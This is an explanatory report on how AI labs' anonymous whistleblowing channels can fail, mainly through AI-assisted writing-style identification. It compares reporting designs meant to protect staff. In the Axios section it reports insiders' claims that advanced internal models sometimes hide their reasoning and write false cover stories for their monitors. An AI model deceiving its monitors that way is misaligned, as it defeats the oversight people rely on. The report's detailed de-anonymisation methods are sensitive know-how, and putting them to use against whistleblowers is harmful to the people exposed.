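The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that, before the comparison, everyone who fits was equally likely to be the author. It probably understates the effect of answering, because a style comparison should be more accurate with 600 words than with 300.

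The most dangerous question is how she learned the result, because it is directly about her access. It is also reasonable, since an investigator needs to know whether she saw the result or heard a rumour. She could often avoid it by saying where the company can find the result, so that the investigator can check the claim without relying on her. OpenAI tells anonymous reporters that it may ask them for more information or a meeting, and that they can choose whether to meet. But it also warns that it may be unable to investigate a report of misconduct that is too vague.

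A whistleblower doesn't have to reply to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, but a long investigation gives her many chances to add details.

### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, regularly rates the labs' whistleblowing policies. Its latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), scores nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. A panel of seven outside experts also gives each company broader grades. The table compares the average policy scores with those in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

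| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores partly measure how much a company discloses, because the institute gives 0 where it finds no information. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey, which it had not done for the previous edition. Some of the increase may reflect better policies, but some surely comes from disclosing policies that already existed.

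The institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way reporting, down from 10 in the previous edition, which also looks wrong because OpenAI's policy describes such a system. Google got 0 as well, although Alphabet's helpline lets anonymous reporters check back for questions. Full marks on this item would add about a quarter of a point to each company's average. That would raise OpenAI to about 5.6 and Google to about 5.9, putting Google ahead of Anthropic, so the order of the top three means little.

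The bigger problem for an anonymous reporter is that none of the 29 items covers whether a company forbids attempts to identify her. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all got 10 for confidentiality, which shows that they promise to protect a reporter's identity, but they may not have considered that her writing style could reveal it.

All nine companies scored 0 for a policy on how long they keep reports and when they delete them. A company that keeps the original text can test it again with each new model. All nine also scored 0 for independent certification of their reporting systems. OpenAI's staff therefore have to take the promise about metadata on trust, which falls short of the "verifiably anonymous" process that the 2024 open letter asked for.

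Every company also got 0 for measuring effectiveness, which would include tracking the share of anonymous reports and the number of whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. Koch has asked the AI labs to do the same, and AIWI treats publishing such figures as a higher level of transparency than publishing the policy.

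The index also records how companies have treated critics, and a good policy does not guarantee good treatment. Meta's score rose while it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. But the recent disputes the institute lists for OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly involve people who complained or spoke under their own names, so they provide evidence about retaliation but little about how often an anonymous channel fails.

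### What insiders say

AIWI and its allies have interviewed current and former lab staff. *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One insider felt poorly informed about the procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using an official channel.

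These quotations were chosen for a campaign, so they can't show how common such distrust is. They also predate some of the policies now in force. The labs could measure trust in their hotlines with an anonymous staff survey, but none has published such a survey.

The first insider's discomfort is reasonable. An employee who asks the Compliance team how anonymous reporting works becomes a suspect if an anonymous report arrives the following week. Publishing the policy where staff can read it without logging in or asking anyone removes that clue.

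### Evidence from other industries

The labs publish no figures, so the best available numbers come from companies that sell hotlines. NAVEX's recent annual benchmarks each cover about two million reports from its customers. At a typical customer, a little over half of reports are anonymous, and investigators conclude that a little under half of the reports they close are at least partly true. They confirm named reports more often than anonymous ones.

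NAVEX has an interest in showing that hotlines are popular and useful, and its customers are not a random sample of employers. Many of the reports concern harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters, which an investigator can check by interviewing witnesses. A dispute over whether a model is safe to release is harder to settle, so the substantiation rate at an AI lab could be quite different.

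The lower rate for anonymous reports does not mean that the people who file them are less truthful. Most of them never log back in to check for questions from the investigator, who may then have to close the case without deciding it. An employee who doesn't return after her first message avoids the exposure described above, but makes it less likely that anyone will confirm her claim.

According to *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies*, three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. That figure covers only award winners, so it leaves out people who didn't go to the regulator because their employer fixed the problem. It still suggests that many whistleblowers have identified themselves before they try to be anonymous, so disguising their writing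 style may not protect them.

AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that the whistleblower had reported internally in more than 90% of retaliation cases against companies under federal law. This does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous, because if 90% of all whistleblowers reported internally, they would make up 90% of the retaliation cases even if reporting externally were equally risky.

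### The companies' case for internal channels

The companies have good reasons to want staff to come to them first. Within days, an internal report can reach someone with the power to delay a launch, while a regulator may first have to learn what a test measured. Transformer reports that Koch, though a critic of the labs, argues that well-run internal systems reduce misconduct and catch risks early. Stubben and Welch (2020) provide some support for this. Using NAVEX's records of American public companies, they found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and smaller government fines. The study can't prove that the reports were the cause, since companies that encourage reporting may be better run in other ways.

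Internal channels also protect secrets, because an employee can show a cleared colleague the details of a model's design without the risk that a competitor will see them. In a statement published with its policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, and argues that its technology matters for national security. OpenAI accepts that staff may go to government agencies without telling the company first.

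The third argument is that people inside the company can ask the right questions. OpenAI calls evaluating a safety concern a "high context endeavor" and prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions at work. Evaluating a concern often does require context. Someone may report an alarming result without knowing that another team has already fixed the fault, and a ten-minute conversation could settle the matter.

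However, these benefits depend on what the company does with a report. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but its separate procedure for AI safety concerns sets no deadlines for either. It does not treat its review of a safety concern as a formal investigation. The Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can escalate the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. It can also conclude that the right people have already decided. If an employee had objected to a launch, for example, she would then have given the company a sample of her writing and a list of facts she knew, and the launch would still go ahead.

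## How exposed are leaks to journalists and pseudonymous posts?

An employee who gets nowhere with her company's own channels may go to a journalist or post under a pseudonym. Both routes reveal the facts that make the story worth telling, but a journalist decides how much of her writing to publish, and a good one can keep most of it out of print. If she posts her own account, all of its text is public and anyone can analyse her style.

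### Paraphrases, quotations and documents

If an employee sends a reporter a two-page account of a cancelled safety test and the reporter paraphrases it, the published text is in the reporter's style. A model asked who wrote it should name the reporter, if anyone. But the article still reveals that somebody knew about the cancellation, and the employer can ask who knew.

A quotation of a sentence or two is too short to identify its author by counting words. A favourite phrase is the greater danger, because a colleague may recognise it. If the source typed the same phrase to a teammate last month, an ordinary search of the company's messages will also find it.

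| What the outlet publishes | Style cues | Content cues | Other clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase | Almost none | The facts the reporter keeps | None |
| A sentence or two of quotation | Few, but perhaps a favourite phrase | The same, plus any in the quotation | Exact words to search for |
| The source's own account in full | All of them | All of them | Layout and formatting |
| A company memo | Those of the memo's author | All of them | Marks that show which copy leaked |
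| A screenshot of a chat | Those of the people chatting | All of them | The clock, the list of channels, unread messages |

The style of a leaked company memo identifies whoever wrote the memo, who may have had nothing to do with the leak. A manager who pastes it into a chatbot to find the leaker could suspect an innocent employee. The leaker is more likely to be identified through the particular copy she leaked.

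That happened in 2017, when The Intercept received a classified report from the US National Security Agency and showed the government a copy to check that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. The agency found that six people had printed it, and that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. She was later sentenced to more than five years in prison. If the reporters had described the report without showing anyone the copy, the agency could still have checked its logs, but it would not have had the creases as evidence that someone had printed the report.

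### More than two dozen sources

The Axios story by Mills shows how much a journalist can do to protect sources. It reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills paraphrases nearly everything her sources told her. She quotes about 50 words from one researcher, whose employer she doesn't name, about the possibility that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

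The paraphrased claims are also broad. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The article gives no model name, test or date for this claim, so it could have come from anyone who had heard about the problem.

Access logs are also less useful when a story has many sources. In the earlier example, only about 10 employees had opened both a test result and the notes of a meeting. Those 10 are the right suspects only if one person supplied both facts. If the reporter learned about the result from one source and the meeting from another, both sources could be outside that group.

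An employer that does find a source will also struggle to show which claims came from her. This could matter a great deal if some of the claims revealed trade secrets and hers did not.

However, more sources give the employer more people to catch. If each of 25 sources had a 5% chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance that the employer would find at least one would be 72%. A source who is caught could come under pressure to name any others they know about, so everyone is safer if the reporter keeps sources from learning who else talked.

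Because the Axios story is vague, readers can't check most of its claims, and a regulator would not know which records to request. OpenAI and Anthropic also didn't have to answer an allegation about a particular test. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back models even if doing so hurt the company.

### What a secure drop system protects

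Many newsrooms accept documents through SecureDrop, free software that the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains. A source reaches the newsroom's page through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide its origin. She uploads files or types a message, and receives a random passphrase that lets her return to read replies. The software encrypts what she sends, and journalists normally open it on a computer that never connects to the internet.

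This hides her network address from the newsroom and from anyone who seizes its server. But her files arrive as she sent them, so the journalists have to remove metadata, such as the author's name stored inside a file, before they publish or share anything.

The whistleblower's words also arrive as she typed them. Whonix's *Stylometry*, a guide for users of an operating system that sends all its traffic through Tor, warns that no operating system disguises a user's writing style and that a few thousand words, or fewer, may be enough to identify an author. Each reply to a follow-up question lengthens the sample, as it does with a company hotline.

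A secure drop system can't change the employer's records either. If only five people opened a document before it appeared in a newspaper, the employer can narrow its search to those five, however the newspaper received it. If the source downloaded the file to a work laptop, the laptop may hold a record of that.

When a whistleblower writes to a journalist, only the newsroom receives her full text. If the reporter paraphrases it and the newsroom keeps the original safe, her employer never sees her writing style. Keeping it safe includes keeping it out of commercial chatbots, since her employer may own one of them.

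### How posts add up

A pseudonymous account has no reporter to remove anything, and it keeps growing. Suppose that each post is only weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the true author, and that the author is one of 3,000 employees who were all equally likely at the start. If the posts are independent, the ratios multiply, and after n posts the probability that she runs the account is

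p = 1.5ⁿ ÷ (1.5ⁿ + 2,999)

| Posts | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 58 | 2% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 53% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 98% |

Real posts are not independent, because the same habit appears in many of them and a colleague may share it, so the evidence grows more slowly than this. With a ratio of 1.2 per post, reaching 50% would take about 44 posts instead of 20, but someone who posts weekly writes 44 in less than a year.

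Facts accumulate in the same way. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that a zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, though each alone fits many people. A pseudonymous poster can reveal similar facts months apart, mentioning a city in March, a degree subject in June and a missed conference in September. An employer can identify the poster more easily than an outsider can, because it can check these facts against its personnel files.

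Each post is also another chance to make a mistake. If one post in a hundred contains something that identifies the writer, an account with 100 posts has a 63% chance of containing at least one such post. Because all the posts share a name, anyone who identifies the writer of one knows who wrote the rest.

A whistleblower who deletes her pseudonymous posts doesn't remove them from existing models. If a model has learned the account's style, it may connect the account to an unsigned report by the same person, and any personal details posted there then become evidence of who wrote the report. AI companies' safeguards offer little protection, since Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name an author.

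Piper, the journalist whom Claude recognised from 125 words, thinks AI can probably unmask anyone who has published a lot under their own name and also writes anonymously, unless they have kept the two styles apart with extreme care for years. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes her but cautions that the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. When someone who had read Techdirt for more than 15 years gave Claude one of their own comments, it suggested that the writer was the site's founder or someone who reads him heavily. Claude had made the same kind of mistake with Piper's friends.

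Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) is a short post about the work by Lermen and colleagues. One commenter on it suggested that people worth an expensive investigation were already in danger and had to be careful, so AI identification mainly affects people nobody would have paid to investigate. This is partly right for AI labs. Ten years ago, a company that believed someone had leaked the design of a model would have hired investigators. It would hardly have done so for an account that complained about rushed safety tests, but now it can check that account for a few dollars. The commenter's point also applies only to the search for facts, and someone who was careful about the facts they revealed may not have been careful about their writing style.

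### Workplace review sites

Sites such as Glassdoor and Blind let employees write about their companies without showing their names. A single review is usually short, so it gives a model less text to analyze than an account with a long history. But the details shown alongside a review can reveal more than its writing style. Glassdoor reviews often show a job title, a location and whether the reviewer still works at the company. If 150 of a lab's 3,000 employees are research engineers, and 40 of those work in the London office, a reviewer's job title and location alone narrow the candidates to 40.

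The site may also know who the reviewer is. Blind asks new users for a work email address to prove where they work, and the confirmation message passes through the employer's mail system. Blind says it keeps these addresses separate from people's accounts, but in 2018 it left exposed a server that held some users' messages together with their work email addresses. In 2024, Glassdoor users complained that the site had added their real names to their profiles without permission. Glassdoor said their reviews remained anonymous, but a company that wins a court order can demand any name the site holds.

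### Buterin's challenge

In 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responded to claims that AI would end online anonymity by asking people to find a document he had published without his name on it. He said it was about Ethereum and dated from this decade. He described it as of medium importance, estimating that between 200 and 2,000 others mattered as much or more. He said he had no idea how hard it would be to find.

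Somebody used AI to find it, and Buterin confirmed the answer. He said he had disguised the text in 2024 by writing it in Chinese, translating it into English with Qwen 2.5, an open model running on his own computer, and correcting the translation by hand. According to Buterin, the AI had picked up on his intellectual habits and the way he explains mathematics and algorithms. These clues completely "bypassed" his disguise, which had covered only the prose.

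His disguise was careful, since very little of the English wording was his and he never sent the draft to a company's servers. The case suggests that a safety researcher who rewrote every sentence of a technical complaint could still be recognisable from how she sets up a problem or which objection she answers first. The document was also about two years old, so the search could use models that did not exist when he wrote it.

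But the contest was much easier than finding a whistleblower. Contestants knew the author and had to find the document, and they had a huge amount of Buterin's signed writing for comparison. They also knew that the document existed, roughly when he had published it and how important it was. An investigator with an unsigned report must find the author, who may have published nothing to compare it with. The contest is more like the task of an employer that already suspects one well-known researcher and wants to know which anonymous posts are hers.

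Luck could also have played a part. If 100 people had each picked a different document at random from a pool of 2,000, there would have been a 5% chance that one of them was right. The clues Buterin describes make a lucky guess unlikely, though an AI's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Buterin also settled the matter by confirming the answer, which a whistleblower would not do.

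### Confirmed unmaskings

Investigators have used writing style, usually together with other evidence, to confirm who wrote several anonymous texts. In the best-known case, J. K. Rowling published a crime novel in 2013 as Robert Galbraith. The Sunday Times received a tip that she had written it and asked the computer scientist Patrick Juola to test the claim. He compared the novel with one of Rowling's and with books by three other crime writers, using four measures, including word lengths and the 100 most common words. Rowling was the closest or second-closest match on every measure, and she admitted writing the novel when the newspaper asked.

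According to Scientific American, computers now do this kind of analysis in seconds, while Mosteller and Wallace spent three years on the Federalist Papers. But Juola had only four candidates to consider because of the tip, which came from a breach of confidence. A partner at Rowling's law firm had told his wife's best friend that Rowling was the author, and the friend revealed it on Twitter. A source who uses a lawyer as an intermediary runs the same risk.

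A case from New Orleans is closer to that of a lab employee with a pseudonymous account. UnHerd mentions that a linguist who had worked on the FBI's Unabomber investigation later exposed a Justice Department lawyer as an anonymous poster. The linguist, James Fitzgerald, was working for a landfill owner whom federal prosecutors were investigating. In 2012, without using a language model, he compared hundreds of comments on a newspaper's website with a court filing by a senior prosecutor, Sal Perricone, and found unusual words such as "dubiety" in both. Perricone admitted writing the comments and resigned. He was not a whistleblower, but he was an insider commenting on his own office's cases, so there were few possible authors.

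In the Unabomber case, the author's family recognised him first. Ted Kaczynski, who had killed three people with homemade bombs, insisted that newspapers publish his 35,000-word manifesto. His brother David and David's wife recognised the ideas as Ted's, and David recognised the phrase "cool-headed logicians". The FBI then compared the manifesto with Kaczynski's letters to help get a search warrant.

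Readers can be just as confident when they name the wrong person. In 2018 the New York Times published an essay by an unnamed senior official who claimed to be resisting President Trump from inside the administration. Many people suspected Vice President Mike Pence because the essay contained the word "lodestar", which he often used in speeches, and his office denied that he had written it. Two years later Miles Taylor, who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, revealed that he was the author. The newspaper had kept his name secret, but it printed the essay in his own words, which gave readers a text to analyse.

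Other identifications remain unconfirmed. Techdirt describes a New York Times reporter's search for the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. Computerised stylometry gave unsatisfactory results, so the reporter compared vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings by hand, and named a man who denies being the creator.

There appears to be no public case of stylometry exposing a source or critic at an AI company, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A company that found a suspect by comparing writing styles would have little reason to announce it, and if it then found an incriminating entry in an access log, it could cite the log instead.

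## Which reporting designs would keep dissent safe?

An anonymous report can expose its author through its style, its content, the employer's access records or the network address it came from. The table shows which of these clues each design hides from the employer.

| Design | Style | Content | Access records | Network address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form with fixed choices | Almost entirely | Partly | No | If an outside body hosts it |
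| Outside intermediary who restates the report | Almost entirely | Partly | No | Yes |
| Escrow that waits for a second report | Until release | Until release | No | Depends on the software |
| Proof of employment without a name | No | No | No | Not by itself |
| Survey that publishes only totals | If there are no comment boxes | Mostly | No | If an outside body hosts it |

The employer already has the access records, so no reporting tool can hide them. A tool can only withhold the facts the employer would need to know which records to search. Any further protection depends on rules about what investigators may do.

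### Fixed choices instead of prose

A whistleblower who picks answers from a list reveals almost nothing about her writing style. Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech and government insiders, opened an online deposit box in January 2025. According to TIME, users choose their industry, employer and the subject of their concern from drop-down boxes.

A form can still identify a reporter by her combination of answers. Six questions with five options each allow 15,625 combinations, about five for every employee at a lab of 3,000. The questions should therefore be about the event, such as "Which records would show this?", which helps an investigator. Questions about the reporter, such as "What is your role?", mostly narrow the list of possible reporters.

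Forms also work badly for new kinds of danger, because somebody has to write the options in advance. An engineer who saw a model do something nobody expected would have to tick "other" and explain. If the form has a box for that explanation, her writing style could identify her, so only someone outside the company should read what she writes there.

### A lawyer who restates the report

Having an outside intermediary, such as a lawyer, restate a report hides the reporter's writing style from the employer at least as well as having a language model paraphrase it. A lawyer can also ask which facts only the reporter knew, since those could reveal who wrote the report. The reporter should check the restatement before it goes out, because a lawyer who has never run a safety test may get the allegation wrong.

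The intermediary becomes the weak point because it holds the information the employer wants. Psst encrypts deposits, but TIME notes that a lawyer has the decryption key and that an adversary could sue to obtain it. Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, should defeat such a lawsuit, but it does not protect against a hacker, a careless employee or a government that ignores the law.

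An insider may also want advice before she decides whether to report. AIWI's *Third Opinion* lets her ask independent experts a question through an anonymous website. She and AIWI choose the experts together, and AIWI contacts them. *Launching Third Opinion* explains that the experts must first promise confidentiality, and that AIWI shares a question only with people the insider has approved.

This could prevent both needless reports and needless silence. But AI safety is a small field, and an expert might recognise the person asking by how she words her question. AIWI could reduce that risk by restating her question too.

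### Waiting for a second report

Some people stay silent because they fear being the only one to speak. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed letting a person deposit an allegation with a trusted agent, who forwards it only if a set number of other people make a matching one. They proposed this mainly for sexual harassment allegations, but also for whistleblowing.

The depositor doesn't know whether she is the first. This makes matching reports more credible, because someone who hasn't seen an earlier allegation can't copy it, though a group could still agree on a story beforehand.

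The drawback is that some reports never leave the escrow. Suppose eight people know about a rigged safety test, and each has a 10% chance of depositing a report, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 57%, but the chance that at least two do is only 19%. In about two-thirds of the cases where somebody deposits a report, nobody else does, so the report is not released.

The escrow can still be worthwhile if it makes people more willing to report. If each of the eight had only a 2% chance of reporting directly, the chance of at least one report would be 15%, slightly less than the 19% with escrow. If they were more likely than that to report directly, the escrow could do harm by holding back reports that would otherwise go straight to an investigator. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors report alone at any time.

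The best-known working example is Callisto, a nonprofit that helps survivors of sexual assault find out whether the same person harmed someone else. The paper *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which even the nonprofit's staff cannot read the reports. The design uses Shamir secret sharing, in which the key to a report is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis.

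Suppose the line is y = 7 + 3x, so the key is 7. One user's report contains the point (1, 10) and another's contains (2, 13). Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so nobody can learn anything about the key from one report. Only one line passes through both points, so anyone who has both reports can calculate the key. The real system uses very large numbers and derives the line from the accused person's identity, so only reports about the same person can be combined to find the key.

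When two reports match, each user gets a lawyer from outside Callisto, and only these lawyers can decrypt the identifying details. Rajan and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because a court could subpoena any report that Callisto's employees were able to decrypt. Attorney-client privilege should protect the details, since the lawyers receive them to give legal advice.

Matching reports is harder at an AI lab because two engineers may describe the same bad decision quite differently, whereas Callisto compares exact identifiers, such as the accused person's phone number. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* presents tools that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built for Psst, which match reports with the same company name and issue tag, such as "AI safety". At an AI lab, that tag would pair people with unrelated concerns, while a much narrower one would miss real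 matches.

An employer could also file a false report and wait for the system to match it with a real one. If the system introduced the two reporters automatically, the employer would learn who the real one was. If each reporter had a separate lawyer, the employer might learn only that someone else had complained, though even that could lead it to search for the person.

There is little evidence so far on how well escrow works for tech staff. In its first year, Psst received about 100 requests for support and 55 deposits, and found at least one match, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away.

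Escrow doesn't make reporters harder to identify. If two members of a team of eight report, each member has a 25% chance of being one of them, compared with 12.5% if only one reports. But two reports make a more credible case, and an employer that punishes both reporters will find it harder to blame poor performance.

### Proving employment without giving a name

A journalist or regulator who receives an unsigned report may reasonably doubt that it came from an insider. A ring signature can resolve this doubt without naming the source, because it proves that someone on a list signed the message but doesn't show who. *How to Leak a Secret*, by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, introduced the method in 2001.

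Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Emil work at a lab, and Chloe wants to sign a report. Each has a public key and a secret key. The public key defines a calculation that anybody can do, but only the owner of the matching secret key can do it in reverse. A simplified version goes like this, counting on a clock that returns to 0 at 100:

1. Chloe runs her report through a standard formula that turns any text into a number. She gets 50, which becomes her target.
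2. She picks a random number for each of the other four and applies that person's public calculation to it. The results are 12, 31, 8 and 40, which add up to 91.
3. All five results must add up to 50 on the clock. Chloe therefore needs 59, because 91 + 59 = 150, which is 50 on the clock.
4. She uses her secret key to find the number that her own public calculation turns into 59.
5. She publishes the report, the five public keys and the five numbers she started with, including her own.

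The journalist applies the five public calculations, adds up the results and gets 50. This shows that somebody on the list used a secret key. But Chloe's number looks just as random as the others, so nothing in the signature identifies her. If anyone changed the report, the target would change and the sum would no longer match it.

Real signatures can't use simple addition, because Rivest and colleagues found that a forger without any secret key could sometimes make the sum work. In their scheme, the five results y₁ to y₅ must instead satisfy

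v = E(y₅ ⊕ E(y₄ ⊕ E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v)))))

Here v is a random starting value, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and E encrypts with a key derived from the report. The calculation must end at the value it started from, which is why the signature is called a ring.

With r people on the list, nobody can identify the signer from the signature with a probability above 1 in r, however powerful their computer. But if Chloe writes the report in her own words, the signature doesn't protect her from a style comparison, and a list of five narrows the candidates to five. She would do better to list the whole company, provided that everyone on the list has a suitable public key. She can list people without their consent, so a list of five can also put four colleagues under suspicion without their knowledge.

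A group signature is similar, except that a manager issues the keys and can identify the signer. It would not protect whistleblowers from the lab if the lab were the manager. An outside manager, such as a retired judge, could be useful for identifying someone who fabricated a report, but staff would have to trust the manager.

Most employees have no public key that outsiders could look up, so newer tools rely on work email. Aztec's *StealthNote* describes an app whose users prove they have an address at a company without revealing which one. One of ASML's tools gives the user a unique code that looks like a shopping list to send from her work account. A server then checks the digital signature that the company's mail system adds to outgoing messages.

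That method leaves a copy of the shopping list in the employer's mail records. An employer that knew about the tool might search for such messages. ASML's browser extension seems safer in this respect, because it checks the user's LinkedIn account for a verified work address without collecting their name.

### Regular surveys

Answering a survey that everyone receives doesn't make an employee stand out the way opening a hotline's website does. A quarterly survey could ask whether staff have seen a safety result misreported, or whether they would feel safe objecting to a launch. It can't replace a report about a particular event, but it can show a board or regulator where to look.

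Outsiders can run such surveys too. AIWI has one for AI staff in which every question is optional, including the one about where they work. It doesn't record network addresses, and it stores contact details separately from the answers. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI.

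Surveys usually protect respondents by withholding results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten people. This doesn't work if everyone in a group gives the same answer. It can also fail when groups overlap. If a department of 20 has six "yes" answers and a team of 19 within it has five, the remaining person must have said yes. The survey's operator should therefore check each new table against those already released.

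A coin can protect people even from the operator. Each person secretly tosses one, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" if it lands tails. Half of the group will say yes because of the coin, so if s is the share who say yes, the estimated true share is

(s − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

If 60% say yes, the estimate is 20%. Only a third of the people who said yes have seen the problem, so a yes doesn't prove that the person who gave it has. This protection makes the estimate less accurate. With 100 people, it could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction, and for a team of eight it would be useless.

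### Rules for the investigator

A company could adopt three rules that apply even when a report reaches it in the author's own words. The first is to have an intake office that is separate from security staff and from any managers a report might criticise. This office would reword each report before anyone else saw it, and would answer to a board committee or an outside body.

The company could also forbid attempts to identify a whistleblower. The ban would have to cover comparing writing samples, searching access logs and giving the text to a contractor, as well as asking directly who wrote it. It should apply to both executives and investigators, and an employee should be able to enforce it as part of her contract.

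Nobody outside the investigation would know about a breach of that ban unless the company recorded what its investigators did. Internal AI tools that can search staff messages, like the one OpenAI reportedly uses to find leakers, should therefore keep a log of every question, who asked it and which files the tool opened. An auditor from outside the security team would review the log, which the people being audited could not edit.

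Random checks would mostly catch repeat offenders. If the auditor reads 5% of all searches, an investigator who makes 20 improper ones has a 64% chance of being caught, but one who makes only one has a 5% chance. The company could do better by having the tool flag any search that contains a passage from a recent report. The flag should go to the auditor and not to security, because sending it to security would circulate the report.

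None of this stops a manager from typing the text into a personal chatbot or recognising a colleague's argument. Restating a report before managers see it helps with both. A ban would still matter in a later lawsuit, because a manager who broke it would struggle to claim that he didn't care who wrote the report.

### Refusals by model providers

Companies that sell language models could train them to refuse to say who wrote an unsigned text. The models rarely refuse now. Desai and colleagues report in *Frontier models need only one text* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but only for under 2% of documents, and most of those were public peer reviews.

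Privacy had little to do with most of the models' failures to give a name. Fable declined in writing or answered that the author was anonymous in 162 cases, and it mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person in only 50 of them.

Refusals also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%) through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 14 (1%) through the programming interface used for the main results. Providers can evidently make refusals more common, but an investigator can switch to the route with fewer refusals.

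Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could block this kind of search. Their system asks a model to summarize some posts, search for similar profiles and rank candidates. Each request looks harmless, and none asks the model to unmask anyone. They suggest that providers could monitor for misuse and that websites could limit bulk downloads of their users' posts, but they are pessimistic about stopping the practice.

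A more basic problem for a whistleblower at an AI lab is that her employer makes the model and can run a version that doesn't refuse to identify authors. A company in another industry could run an open model on its own computers, where nobody outside the company can monitor it.

Refusals would still help against a curious colleague or a manager who acts on impulse, and they would spare some innocent people from being confidently misidentified. They would also hinder historians, and writers who want to check how recognisable they are. A provider could hinder them less by refusing only when the text looks like a workplace complaint or a leak.

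### Follow-up, false reports and theft

Investigators object that they can't question someone they can't reach. An intermediary can pass on their questions, but slowly, and it may not understand a technical answer. It could employ an adviser who knows how labs test models. It could also send the whistleblower all the questions in one batch, so that investigators learn less from the timing of her replies.

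A malicious employee might use anonymity to harm a rival, and requiring proof of employment wouldn't prevent this because it only keeps out strangers. Ordinary ring signatures also make it easier for one employee to pose as several witnesses, because nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same person. Some later versions reveal when someone has signed twice, and a lawyer who speaks to everyone who files a report would probably notice too.

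The person accused also has a right to respond. A company should not discipline anyone on an anonymous report alone, and it doesn't have to if the whistleblower says where to find the evidence. If the company's own files show that someone deleted 40 test results, it hardly matters who pointed this out or why.

The same approach helps with credibility. The journalist Sandrine Rigaud, quoted by GIJN, warns that AI makes forged leaks more convincing, so a document from an unknown source now needs more checking. A signature proving that the source works at the lab would not show that an attached memo was real, but a regulator who can demand the original from the company doesn't have to rely on the source's copy.

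Theft is the strongest reason to let a company search. If someone copies a model's weights, the company must be able to examine access logs and devices quickly, and a ban on identifying whistleblowers should not prevent that. Usually, a theft investigation starts with the stolen file, while a search for a whistleblower starts with the text of a complaint.

When a leak contains both a safety warning and a design secret, an independent reviewer should decide whether the company may look for the author and what it may examine before any search begins. A review afterwards would come too late, because the company would already know the author's name. An employee who stole something could still be punished for the theft, but not for the warning.

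### The case for named dissent

Some reformers would focus mainly on protecting people who give their names. A named whistleblower can answer questions and explain how she knows something, and people can judge her motives. Many whistleblowers have already complained to a manager, so they have little anonymity left to protect. Models will also keep getting better at identifying authors, which weakens anonymity but not legal protection.

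Jacob Coxon, for example, spoke openly after leaving. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

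His name made the warning more persuasive. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of its technology. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor. Readers couldn't have weighed either fact if the post had been anonymous.

But Coxon gave a general warning and did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failure, so he had no internal source or document to protect. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared future pressure to do so. He also gave up his job and unvested shares to speak freely, which a colleague with a family to support or a visa tied to her employer might be unable to do. And once he had left, he could no longer see what the company did.

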